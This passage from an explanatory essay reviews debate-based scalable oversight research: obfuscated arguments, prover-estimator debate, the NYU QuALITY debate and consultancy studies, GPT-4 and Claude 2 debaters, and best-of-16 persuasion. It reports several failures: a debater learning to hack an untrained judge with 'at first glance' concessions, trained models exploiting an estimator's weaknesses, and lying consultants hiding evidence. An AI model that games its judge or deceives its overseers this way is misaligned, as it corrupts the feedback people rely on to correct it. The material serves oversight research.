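The change to scoring shows how a reasonable-looking rule can reward dishonesty. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the liar says 99.99%. If the more accurate forecast simply wins, the liar wins 98% of the time. Under the new rule, the liar gains a little when the claim is true but loses so much when it is false that the honest debater scores better on average.

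The researchers were looking for failures to fix and did not run a controlled comparison, so the evidence that these changes helped is mostly their own impression. The failures are better established, because the team produced them in actual debates.

### Obfuscated arguments

None of these rules solved the problem of obfuscated arguments, which Barnes and Christiano describe in the same post. These arguments are long and wrong, but the honest debater may be unable to point to the faulty step, even when certain that the conclusion is false.

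Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. Quick tests show that it is not prime, but nobody has found its factors. Here is a version of the example:

1. The liar claims that the number is prime. To support this, the liar says that no number from 2 up to its square root divides it.
2. The claim is false, because the smaller of the two prime factors lies in that range.
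3. The liar splits the range in half and says that neither half contains a factor. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false but can only guess which.
4. The liar splits the chosen half again, and so on. It takes about 1,024 halvings to get down to a single number, so an opponent who guesses every time has about a 1 in 2¹⁰²⁴ chance of ending at the factor.
5. The debate almost certainly ends at a number that does not divide RSA-2048. The judge checks it, finds that the liar is right about it, and awards the liar the win.

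In the prime-counting game from 2018, Bob always knew which half to challenge because he could count the primes himself, so the judge could infer that a claim was true if Bob could not refute it. With RSA-2048, the honest debater would fail to refute the argument whether it was right or wrong, so the judge can't infer anything from that failure.

The judge cannot fix this by distrusting every long argument that survives, because honest arguments can be long too. One mistake may be enough to invalidate an honest argument, so a liar can respond by claiming that it must contain an error somewhere. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater says is probably sound and the other says probably contains a mistake. Checking a step may not settle the question, since every step of the honest argument is correct and so is almost every step of the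 dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano doubted that RSA-2048 itself would defeat debate, because an honest debater might persuade the judge that finding the number's factors is much harder than checking a proof that it has some. They were more worried about physics because, as far as they could tell, they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. In their method, the liar starts with a statement that is probably true if the liar's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The liar argues that the statement is true and that it implies the answer, then defends both claims in the same way.

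In formal logic, the liar can defend a false conclusion F by picking a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then claiming "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, the false claim is "A implies F"; otherwise it is "A". The liar then splits each claim in the same way, which gives four claims with one false, then eight with one false, and so on.

Some of the honest arguments were hardly easier to check than the dishonest ones. Two of them already ran to about 30 statements when Barnes and Christiano had written out less than half of each. A judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single step to side with the honest debater on it. The researchers had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws in the dishonest arguments, so the physics examples show that capable people can get stuck, but not how often this would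 happen.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that an honest debater with limited computing power can establish only claims it could verify within those limits, which is much less than the original theory implied. They also thought experiments with people were no longer the best way to make progress, and recommended theory and experiments with models instead.

### A debater who gives probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond to the problem by no longer requiring the critic to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks her argument into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each claim is to be true. Each round works like this:

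1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. She splits the claim into smaller claims that together determine whether it is true.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how they depend on each other.
4. These imply a new probability for the original claim. If it differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction that Alice predicted, she gains points in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses them.
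5. Alice picks one of the smaller claims for the next round. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's new probabilities.

Suppose Alice presents ten claims, knowing that one is false but not which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and give each a 10% chance of being false. These estimates are consistent with his view that the whole argument fails. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, but Bob has already given it a 90% chance of being true, so she gains little by showing that he was slightly too doubtful. Under the older rules, Bob would have had to find the false claim.

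An honest Alice must also be able to win. If Bob denies a true answer, he must either keep giving false probabilities until a human judge exposes him, or start telling the truth in some round and contradict his earlier figures. Alice knows the answers to her own claims, so she can predict which way his probabilities will move. The points at stake grow by a fixed factor each round, so her eventual gain outweighs her earlier losses.

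The theorem makes this precise with a number ρ (rho) for how sensitive a claim is to errors in the smaller claims supporting it. If each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the main claim changes with probability at most ρε. In a debate with d levels below the original question, an honest Alice with a suitable argument can expect at least 1/ρ^(d+1) points, however clever Bob is. If Alice is right on a share s of the questions, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average to at most s/ρ^(d+1) points plus a small margin. Alice therefore does best by answering correctly. The second guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so individual debates can still go wrong.

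Bob doesn't need vastly more computing power than Alice, as long as each claim splits into only a few parts. For q parts, the bound on his computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. The theorem also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The procedure that constructs him in the proof requires the right answers, so developers cannot use it to train him.

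The guarantee for honest arguments requires them to be stable, meaning that ρ is small. In the earlier example of a claim that two thirds of papers support, a quarter of the supporting papers would have to be wrong to change the answer, so ρ is 4. But if an argument has 100 steps that must all be correct, as in many mathematical proofs, ρ is 100. Without stability, Bob's small errors on each part can add up to a large error on the main claim.

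Stability matters for accepting true arguments but isn't needed to reject false ones. If the only argument Alice can find is unstable, the method tends to reject it, even when it is correct and she knows the answer to every part. The paper's 2026 version corrects a mistake in the original theorem, which defined stability using the wrong probabilities.

Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about obfuscated arguments. She wrote in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary of the paper, that the method does not solve the examples in her original post. She had asked how to tell honest long arguments from dishonest ones, and rejecting both does not solve that problem. The method's usefulness therefore depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, and nobody has established how many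 do.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models with the method. Their prover and estimator both began as copies of a one-billion-parameter model, tiny by current standards. The two models debated questions from QuALITY, and stronger models replaced human judgement at the end. The paper reports that training did not produce truthful reasoning, and that the models instead exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative behaviour. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what models can learn in training, not just the models' size. Yet before training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability, so the experiment is weak evidence about how more capable models would do.

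### Short written arguments about long stories

Researchers at New York University (NYU) later tested a much simpler format than OpenAI's on a larger scale. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used questions from the QuALITY dataset about stories of roughly 5,000 words. For each question, the researchers kept the right answer and a wrong one that hurried readers had chosen or that careful readers had rated the most plausible.

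Fourteen experienced writers, chosen from 112 applicants through a paid trial, wrote the arguments. Each writer read the whole story and argued for one assigned answer in up to 500 characters, supported by one to three verified quotes. Writers earned a bonus for every judge they persuaded, and the bonus was five times larger for defending a wrong answer than a right one. They worked separately, so neither side replied to the other.

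The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds with the full story. Some saw only the story, some also saw both sides' quotes, and some saw the quotes and the arguments. Clicking on a quote took them to that place in the story. The table shows how often they were right, depending on how the researchers had chosen the wrong answer:

| Who found the wrong answer tempting | Story only | Story and quotes | Story, quotes and arguments |
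|---|---|---|---|
| Both hurried and careful readers (about half the questions) | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Careful readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

The quotes helped, but judges in all three groups were slightly less accurate when they also saw the arguments than when they saw the quotes alone.

Many judges probably gave the arguments little attention. Those who could read them took a median of 57 seconds, only 3 seconds longer than those who saw just the quotes, although two full-length arguments come to about 170 words. In a survey of 91 judges, 51 said they used the arguments, while 21 had ignored them from the start or stopped using them after being misled. Judges who said they read the arguments were no more accurate than those who said they ignored them. Judges were slightly more likely to choose an answer if its argument was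 longer, although length was unrelated to which answer was right.

Parrish and colleagues suspected that the missing ingredient was an exchange between the two sides. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), they hired new professional writers to attack the existing arguments. They also chose their judges more carefully, keeping the best 16 of 32 from a pilot, and gave them five minutes for each judgement. Judges gave one answer after the first arguments and another after the counter-arguments. They could abstain, and the researchers varied how strongly the pay encouraged them to do so. All judges saw quotes and had access to the story:

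| Pay for abstaining | What judges saw besides the story and quotes | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Nothing more (first judgement) | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
| Lower | Arguments | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% |
| Lower | Arguments and counter-arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Higher | Nothing more (first judgement) | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% |
| Higher | Arguments | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% |
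| Higher | Arguments and counter-arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The rise to 64.7% in the last row does not show that counter-arguments helped, because judges who saw no arguments improved about as much on their second judgement, to 66.7%. When abstaining paid less, judges who saw no arguments stayed at 74.8%. Excluding abstentions, judges in this condition were right 81% of the time without arguments and 78% with them. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant, but with just 16 judges, the study could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

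### Why the arguments did not help

Lack of time may explain part of the first result, but it explains the second poorly. The researchers set the five-minute limit after timing good judges in the pilot. Half of those judges spent less than 73 seconds on the first arguments, 56 seconds on the counter-arguments and two minutes on the story. Even in the first study, pilot judges who saw arguments did about equally well with 60, 90 or 120 seconds.

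A better explanation is that the judges did not depend on the debaters, because they could search the story themselves and use the quotes to go straight to the relevant passages. They were already right about three quarters of the time, so the arguments could help only on the remaining questions. Some of those were about interpretation, such as a story's mood, where Parrish and colleagues thought both answers were partly defensible. On such questions, even a perfect debate may not lead the judge to the answer marked as correct.

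The liars also faced little pressure in this format. Each side made one argument and received one rebuttal. Nobody had to answer the rebuttal or defend a particular claim through several rounds, as the OpenAI rules required. One extra turn made no measurable difference, but it was far too short to test whether a longer debate would narrow the disagreement to something the judge could check.

The judges could not ask questions either, so if they misunderstood an argument, the writer had no way to find out. The same problem had ruined Irving and Askell's first computer science debate. Letting judges ask questions is not enough by itself, though, since the early physics debates failed even when judges could talk to the debaters. Michael and colleagues changed all three conditions in their 2023 study at NYU, where the judge could not read the text but could ask questions, and the debate could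 run for many rounds.

Poor writing does not explain the results. The writers were competent adults who had read the whole story and earned more if they persuaded the judge. The researchers rated a sample of the arguments and counter-arguments out of 10, and the average was above 7 for both right and wrong answers. About nine in ten of the sampled counter-arguments clearly responded to the argument they attacked. These debaters could argue in a way that the language models of 2018 could not, and judges still did no better with their arguments. However, the writers had little practice at debating, so more skilled debaters might have done better even in this format.

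## Longer debates over a hidden text: trained people and GPT-4 compared

Michael and colleagues used the same QuALITY stories as the 2022 studies, which had found no benefit from debate, but their debates were longer and the judge took part. Between February and August 2023, 19 people at NYU took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal argument. GPT-4 replaced the human debaters in some sessions, but the judges were always people.

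In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (2023), Bowman, the study's senior author, said the team started with human debaters because language models "weren't quite reliable enough to be interesting". In early 2023, the best models could only just do the task.

### The format

The questions came from the hardest part of QuALITY. Most people who had 45 seconds with the story had answered them wrong, while everyone who read it without a time limit had answered them right. The researchers dropped questions that one or two sentences could settle, because a debater could win those with a single quote. Each debate set the right answer against the wrong one that careful readers had rated the best decoy. The stories were old science fiction, about 27,700 characters long on average. Judges could hardly guess the answers without reading them, and in 91% of debates they began by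 giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

A debate ran as follows:

1. The judge reads the question and the two answers, and gives a probability for each.
2. The debaters write opening statements at the same time, without seeing each other's.
3. The judge comments, asks questions and gives new probabilities, which the debaters can see.
4. The judge either stops, which makes the latest probabilities the verdict, or pays a small penalty for another round.
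5. In later rounds, debater A writes first and debater B can respond. The judge then returns to step 3.

Each debater had 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of verified quotes. Together, the two debaters could quote at most 1.8% of an average story per round. The judge saw neither speech until both were finished, because liars often took longer to write theirs.

Several of these rules came from pilot debates in late 2022. When judges could not speak, debaters were unsure whether they had already refuted a point, and an opponent could bait them into arguing it again. Honest debaters agreed to stop too early because they overestimated how clear their case was to someone who had not read the story. The debaters give their openings simultaneously so that the dishonest debater has to commit to an account of the plot before seeing the honest debater's account.

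Judges had to work out which answer the question writer had marked as correct. The researchers did not tell them to vote against anyone caught lying, since an honest debater might have misread the story. In practice, judges usually turned sharply against a debater they caught in an obvious lie.

### Why the consultant is a worst case

Consultancy puts the judge in the position of an RLHF rater, with one expert and no independent way to check the expert's claims. A model trained with RLHF may mislead people only occasionally, which would be hard to study. Consultancy therefore makes the expert defend the wrong answer half the time, which also gives the judge the same 50% starting point as in a debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same situation as the judge in consultancy.

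The judge knows which answer the consultant is defending, but not whether it is right. A lying consultant therefore can't force the judge to guess by refusing to answer questions, because the refusal would reveal the lie.

Bowman described two safeguards in the team's debates. The judge should commit to an answer only after seeing a fully satisfactory case for it, and an opponent is there to attack every claim. Consultancy removes only the opponent, who is also the only person arguing for the other answer, so comparing debate with consultancy cannot show whether judges benefit from the rebuttals or just from hearing both sides. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) later separated these two effects by showing a judge the speeches of two opposing consultants who never respond to each other.

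The post *Open consultancy* argues that the even split makes the baseline too weak. If true answers are usually easier to defend, a consultant that can choose its answer and is rewarded for convincing the judge will learn to choose true ones. One of the researchers behind the consultancy experiments replied that the split was only meant for measurement. If a consultant were right 90% of the time, a judge who believed everything would score 90% without supervising anything. Debaters trained to win would also learn to pick defensible answers, so open consultancy should be compared with a debate in which the debaters can choose their answers too. The 2023 comparison therefore measures how much an opponent helps when the expert is as likely to be lying as not. It is much weaker evidence about supervising a model that is usually honest.

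### The judge's score

At the end of a session, the judge received a score:

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stopped at 50% before reading any arguments would score −1, and a perfect score is 0.

Because the score is logarithmic, judges do best on average by reporting what they believe. If a judge thinks one answer is 70% likely, reporting 70% gives an expected score of −0.88, before the deduction for rounds. Reporting 99% gives −2.00, because the judge has a 30% chance of being wrong and losing 6.6 points. The deduction for continuing is small by comparison. For a judge who is 90% confident, another round is worth 0.05 points if it raises that confidence by about two percentage points.

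A debater's score was log₂ of the probability that the judge finally gave to their answer. There was no penalty for long debates, since that would have given a losing debater a reason to lose quickly. The scores determined only leaderboard places, and everyone earned an hourly wage.

The researchers published one question that they ran in all four conditions. It asks why Pashkov, a Russian spy in *The Cool War*, sells small arms to two Cuban agents. The right answer is that he wants to use them as scapegoats, and the wrong one is that he wants them to make trouble for the Americans.

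In the human debate, the liar had an obvious quote to use, since Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." After the opening statements, the judge gave the right answer a probability of only 30%. By the third round, the honest debater had quoted the sentence in which Pashkov leaves an invoice, taken from the Cubans, in a stolen car. The judge noticed that the liar had not contested this, and ended the debate with 99% on the right answer. The score was log₂(0.99) − 0.15, or −0.16.

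In the human consultancy, the consultant defended the wrong answer for eleven rounds. The judge asked what someone on the other side would cite, and later asked for the first and last 500 characters of the story. The consultant complied and even mentioned that the Cubans were arrested, but left out the planted invoice. One passage the consultant quoted begins fewer than 30 words after the sentence about the invoice. The judge suspected that something was missing but gave the right answer a probability of only 40%. The score was log₂(0.4) − 0.55, or −1.87, much worse than if the judge had never started.

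### Results with human experts

The team collected 413 sessions:

| Experts | Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quoted characters per round (limit 500) | Share of quoted text that was repeated | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | 3% | −0.89 |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | 2% | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | 35% | −1.20 |
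| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | 26% | −1.16 |

When people acted as the experts, judges were right 10 percentage points more often in debates than in consultancies. Debates were 68% as long as consultancies and revealed less of the story, 3.5% on average compared with 5.8%. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim in a debate becomes more credible when the opponent fails to refute it, while a consultant has to support every claim with evidence.

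These figures are partial evidence against the worry that experiments with an information gap only measure how much text the judge sees. Judges saw more of the story in consultancies than in debates, yet did worse. But who chooses the text also matters, and in a debate, someone defending the right answer always chooses half of it. In the 2022 experiments, all of the benefit came from the quotes. This study did not test judges who read both sides' quotes without the arguments, so it is unclear how much the arguments contributed.

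Flawed questions limited how accurate judges could be. Based on the debaters' ratings, the researchers estimated that even an ideal judge would agree with the official answer only about 92.5% of the time. One question asked for the specialties of two groups of doctors, and both answer choices were wrong. One debater opened by saying so, quoted the true specialties, and then argued about what the question writer must have been thinking.

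The 10-point advantage of debate over consultancy is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04, or 0.0487 after adjusting for which judges took part). With samples of this size, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 21 points. Some of the advantage may also reflect practice. Debates began in February, but consultancy started only in June and GPT-4 joined in July, while the pool of participants changed. When the team began meeting regularly to review sessions that had gone wrong, participants had plenty of experience with human debates but were still learning how to question consultants. The statistical adjustment accounts for differences between judges, but not for how much practice each judge had with each format.

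### GPT-4 as debater and consultant

GPT-4 received the full story, the rules and two example sessions by people. It was instructed to persuade the judge and never to concede its answer. Judges chose the correct answer about equally often in its debates (78%) and its consultancies (80%).

The GPT-4 debate about *The Cool War* shows what went wrong. Over seven rounds, 12 of the 14 speeches contained the same line about a disturbance close to the United States. The honest copy mentioned the planted invoice in its first speech but quoted nothing about it until the fourth round. The lying copy openly agreed that Pashkov had framed the Cubans, a concession that a competent opponent would have exploited, but the honest copy barely used it. The judge gave up, calling the exchange "circular at this point", and chose the right answer with 65% confidence. The resulting score was −0.97, almost the same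 as if there had been no debate.

GPT-4 supplied less than half as much new quoted text per round as people did. About a third of the text it quoted in debates was repeated, although its prompt included several instructions not to reuse quotes. On a scale from 1 to 5, judges gave GPT-4 an average of 1.6 and people 2.5 for how well they dealt with the opponent's arguments. For quality of evidence, the averages were 2.2 and 2.5.

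GPT-4 was also bad at deceiving judges. Human consultants who defended a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 13% of the time. Judges were wrong more often, 26% of the time, when GPT-4 defended the right answer. A clumsy lie is strong evidence that the consultant is defending the wrong answer. Finding no lie leaves some doubt, because the consultant may be honest or may not have told a detectable lie yet.

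Judges learned to exploit this. They asked GPT-4 to summarise the whole story, which could reveal the right answer even when GPT-4 was supposed to hide it. They also asked it about the opposing answer, and its reply often revealed that it was defending the wrong one. They learned to distrust speeches with few quotes, or with quotes that had little to do with the claims around them. These tricks would have worked less well against a person who was trying to win.

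The GPT-4 sessions were a poor test of debate. Unlike the models of 2018, GPT-4 could write coherent arguments, and it had read a story that the judge had not. But it could not deceive or rebut well enough to make the comparison informative. With debaters this weak, the two formats would probably give similar results whether or not debate works with better debaters.

### Where judges went wrong

The researchers read every human session that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled the causes. A session could have several. These are the most informative categories:

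| Cause | Share of wrong consultancies | Share of wrong debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence out of a lying consultant | 52% | does not apply |
| Honest side failed to use important evidence | 20% | 46% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 20% | 38% |
| Liar played on a false intuition of the judge | 24% | 29% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 8% | 25% |
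| Honest side did not respond to the opponent | 0% | 21% |
| Judge misread the question | 4% | 17% |
| Judge stopped right after changing sides | 4% | 8% |
| Honest side said something false and the judge found out | 4% | 8% |

In consultancy, the judge has to discover what the consultant is hiding without an opponent's help, which can work. In one case, the question was about the main benefit of becoming a "changeling", a person in the story with a surgically altered body. The consultant argued for superhuman powers, but the right answer was efficient labour and shorter prison sentences. The interface showed the position of every quote in the story, so the judge could see the gaps between them and asked the consultant to fill one in. The consultant quoted the words on either side but left out the middle. The judge asked again and learned from the missing words that hardly anyone wanted to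 become a changeling. The judge had earlier been 75% confident in the wrong answer, but after nine rounds was 90% confident in the right one. Michael and colleagues describe this success as unusual, and a longer text would have far more gaps to search.

The mistakes in debates look easier to fix. In a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge stopped after the opening statements, before either side could respond to the other. One of these judges stopped at 70% confidence in the wrong answer, assuming another round would bring nothing new. In another 8%, the judge changed sides and stopped at once, so neither debater could challenge the new reasoning. Requiring one more round in both situations would address this.

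Honest debaters lost some debates through their own choices. In a debate about the story *Stalemate in Space*, the honest debater claimed that an unnamed woman had committed a killing that was the heroine's doing. The opponent quoted passages that placed the heroine at the scene, and the judge gave 99% to the wrong answer. The judge lost more than 6.8 points, over forty times the loss in the human debate about Pashkov.

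The researchers conclude that better debaters would make fewer of the mistakes that spoil debates, while better consultants would hide evidence more successfully. This is plausible, but their error analysis supports it only weakly. The percentages describe about 24 wrong debates and 25 wrong consultancies, so 46% means 11 debates. Some of the people who labelled the errors had also taken part as debaters and judges. More importantly, the analysis covers only sessions the judge got wrong. It is unsurprising that the honest side could have argued better in debates it lost, and a similar review of debates the liar lost might reveal just as many missed chances to deceive. The researchers acknowledge that a liar's mistakes are harder to find, because someone has to invent a better lie and then guess whether the judge would have believed it.

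### How far to trust a confident judge

A wrong verdict does less harm if the judge is unsure of it, because people relying on it then know to be careful. To measure calibration, the researchers grouped judgements into bands of 10 percentage points by stated confidence, and compared the average confidence in each band with the share of judgements that were correct. The average gap for final judgements was 11 points in human debates and 16 or 17 points in the other three conditions.

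When judges were less than 90% confident, they were right more often than they expected in human debates and less often than they expected in human consultancies. Above 90%, they were overconfident in every condition. In human debates, verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time.

In three of the four conditions, all except human debate, the average judge scored below −1, and so would have done better by reporting 50% without listening. Overconfidence explains these low scores. Judges of GPT-4 consultancies were right 80% of the time but averaged −1.16. If they had been right just as often but reported 80% confidence every time, they would have averaged about −0.93, even with the same deduction for the number of rounds.

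Michael and colleagues also hope good calibration will help judges cope with obfuscated arguments. If neither side can explain where a long argument fails, a well-calibrated judge can stay near 50%. The researchers saw little sign of such arguments in their own debates, although questions about short stories give a liar less room for them than the physics problems did. They also consider a stricter rule, under which judges decide only when one side has proved its answer. That would be safer, but judges could no longer treat an opponent's failure to refute a claim as evidence for it, and the 2018 proposal relies on that inference to keep debates short.

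The researchers disagree somewhat about how easily judges could improve. The paper presents the most common errors as fixable with training and better incentives, and notes that the two best judges together judged 36 human debates and got them all right. Bowman was more cautious and saw no easy way to make the method really robust. The students had come in for several hours a week over several months and regularly discussed how to judge carefully, but judges still confidently chose the wrong answer to 6% or 7% of the questions.

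### Does skill help debate and hurt consultancy?

The paper's most ambitious claim is that debate works better as debaters improve. When skilled people took the place of GPT-4, judge accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy. If that pattern held for models stronger than people, debate would become more useful just as ordinary human feedback became less reliable.

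The accuracy figures alone can't establish this. Neither GPT-4 condition differed significantly from either human condition. The gap between debate and consultancy differed by about 12 points between GPT-4 and people, but with these sample sizes the margin of error on that difference is about 16 points either way. After the adjustment for differences between judges, GPT-4 consultancy matched human debate in accuracy.

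Separating honest from dishonest consultants makes the evidence about consultancy stronger. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for dishonest GPT-4, a difference too large to put down to chance. Skill also helped honest consultants. Assuming the human consultancies were split evenly between right and wrong answers, judges were right about 88% of the time with honest people and 74% with honest GPT-4. Judges were less accurate overall with human consultants than with GPT-4 because skill helped the dishonest consultants more.

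However, the gap in lying may not reflect general ability, since GPT-4's honesty training may have made it worse at defending wrong answers. The researchers also say they may not have refined its prompt enough to bring out its full ability.

The effect of skill on debate is even harder to predict, because both sides improve. The result depends on whether honest debaters gain more than liars, which is the 2018 paper's central claim in another form. The human debates show only that these particular liars usually lost, and some of them did not try very hard. In one transcript the researchers picked at random, the liar's entire second speech was "judge have you considered voting for me because it would make me happy". There may be better strategies for lying that nobody in the study found. For the same reason, Michael and colleagues warn against training debaters only from models that already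 have honesty training. Powerful lies might then first appear in much stronger systems, before honest debaters had learned to answer them.

In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* (2024), Michael reported that experiments with tuned models had since found the predicted pattern in both formats, but cautioned that the AI judge in one of them believed consultants about 90% of the time. Later work by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, is more specific about the skill that matters. They found that debate beat open consultancy in three of five pairings of newer models. In those three, the critic recognised wrong answers better than the judge did, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of merely summarising them.

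## Language models tuned to persuade

Because GPT-4 lied clumsily and repeated quotes, it remained unclear whether more persuasive models would help or mislead a judge. Two projects that overlapped with the NYU study tried to find out, again using QuALITY questions about a text the judge could not see. One trained its debaters to persuade, while the other had them write many drafts of each speech and kept the most convincing.

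### One speech each

Ansh Radhakrishnan, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, described the first project in a 2023 progress update. The debaters and the judge were all versions of the company's model Claude 2. In earlier attempts at Anthropic, models had failed to engage with their opponents and could not stay coherent over several rounds, so in the new format each debater gave only one speech. Neither debater saw the other's speech, so each had to guess the most obvious objections and answer them in advance.

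Debaters could quote as much of the text as they liked. Software compared each quote with the text and labelled it verified or unverified, and the judge had instructions to trust only verified quotes. The software could reject a quote over a small copying error, which could hurt an honest debater. In one published debate, the question was where Dan takes Blote, a character who wants a time machine. The right answer was a prison, but the liar argued for a time machine factory. The honest debater quoted Dan's remark that "this is where they do time". The software labelled that quote unverified but verified all the liar's quotes.

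In training, one model wrote the speeches for both answers. The reward for a speech was the judge's score for that speech's answer minus its score for the other answer, so one side gained exactly what the other lost. Radhakrishnan also trained the judge at the same time, by showing it the correct answers to 1,586 questions. The table gives its accuracy on 500 other questions:

| Training steps | Judge that read the speeches | Judge that saw only the question and answers |
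|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The benefit over direct answering grew from about 6 points to 11. Each figure in the middle column averages over the same mix of weaker and stronger debaters, so the increase reflects a better judge, not better debaters. Later versions of the debaters did beat earlier ones more often, but the judge was not clearly more accurate when both debaters were more persuasive. Radhakrishnan attributed this to the models' limited ability.

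In early runs where the judge was not trained, the debater learned to hack the judge. When arguing for a wrong answer, it would first concede that the right one might seem correct "at first glance", then say that a closer look favoured its own. The judge tended to favour arguments phrased this way, whatever the evidence. Training the judge as well solved the problem, but that requires questions with known answers, so a developer would have to hope that the judge's resistance to such tricks carries over to questions without them.

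### Sixteen drafts of every speech

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, left their models untrained but let them answer each other. Quanta Magazine later counted this paper among the first empirical evidence that a debate between two language models helps a judge. The researchers settled on a hidden text after debates without one had failed. Their format worked as follows:

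1. Both debaters read the story, the question and the two answers. Their instructions are identical except for the answer they have to defend, and do not reveal which answer is correct.
2. Before each speech, a debater plans on a private scratchpad that neither the judge nor the opponent sees.
3. The debaters write at the same time, for three rounds. The instructions suggest making a case in the first round, attacking the opponent's case in the second and answering the opponent's criticism in the third.
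4. A speech can have up to 150 words, or 300 in consultancy, which limits the whole transcript to 900.
5. Software verifies a quote if it matches the story exactly, ignoring punctuation and capital letters.
6. The judge reads the transcript and picks an answer.

To make the debaters more persuasive, the researchers used best-of-16 sampling, in which the debater writes 16 drafts of each speech. A "preference model", which is GPT-4-Turbo with almost the same instructions as the judge, reads each draft beside a dummy opponent that only says its own answer is best. Like the judge, the preference model has not read the story. The draft that makes it most confident in the debater's answer becomes the speech. This method favors whatever persuades a copy of the judge, true or not, much as training would, but it leaves the model unchanged. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves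 Judge Accuracy* later trained a debater on the verdicts.

Getting models to lie took considerable work. Their honesty training often led them to concede when defending a wrong answer, even when told not to. When Khan and colleagues gave the lying side its own tips on deception, it tended to admit that its answer was wrong. Such concessions make debate look very accurate, but only because the liar has given up. The researchers therefore chose the instructions that won the most debates across both sides, rather than those that gave the most accurate verdicts.

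### How often judges were right

The human judges were 21 online workers, selected from 30 after a week of training and a week of tests. The researchers kept people who tended to agree with the others and explained their decisions well. The researchers ignored whether people had answered the hard questions correctly, because someone supervising a superhuman system would not know which answers were correct. In the main experiment, the judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions.

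| Judge | Direct answering | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

A model judge that read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time. Debate therefore closed about three fifths of the gap between a model that knew nothing about the story and one that had read it, while consultancy closed about an eighth. The model figures come from the same small set of questions, but debate also beat consultancy on a larger set of 400.

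With human judges, debate's 10-point lead over consultancy matches the lead in the NYU study, where human experts did the arguing. The difference was clearly significant when judges read finished transcripts (p = 0.001) but only barely significant when they could ask questions during the session (p = 0.048). The evidence is somewhat weaker than the number of judgements suggests, because several people judged each question. However, the researchers had already run seven smaller experiments with other questions, and debate came out ahead in every one that included both formats. The figure for direct answering is less reliable because it comes from a separate batch of 24 questions.

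One debate shows how an opponent can help the judge. The question was what a girl called Teena does with her friend Eddie. The right answer was that they go prospecting and find no radioactivity, and the wrong one was that Eddie teaches her about isotopes on a hike. The dishonest debater quoted a verified passage in which Eddie explains how scientists make elements radioactive. The honest debater replied that this conversation took place later, at dinner, and quoted Teena's mother asking Eddie to explain what a radioisotope is. The judge assigned the right answer a probability of 85%. A consultant, who has no opponent, could have used the same passage without anyone mentioning the dinner.

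Judges were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. Khan and colleagues read all 161 of these cases. In 74% of the misjudged consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a lying consultant. In 67% of the misjudged debates, the honest debater had chosen its quotes badly. In one of these debates, the question was what a character called Paul is doing in Tangier. In the story, two aliens tell each other their business. One is researching human flesh for a meat company and the other is scouting for thrill-seeking tourists. Each debater quoted one of these lines and attributed it to Paul. In the story's next sentence, Paul frowns and complains that the tourists' habits could spoil good meat, which shows that he is the meat researcher. The honest debater never quoted that sentence, and repeated its first quote in all three rounds. The judge leaned towards the wrong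 answer with 55% confidence.

### A rating for persuasiveness

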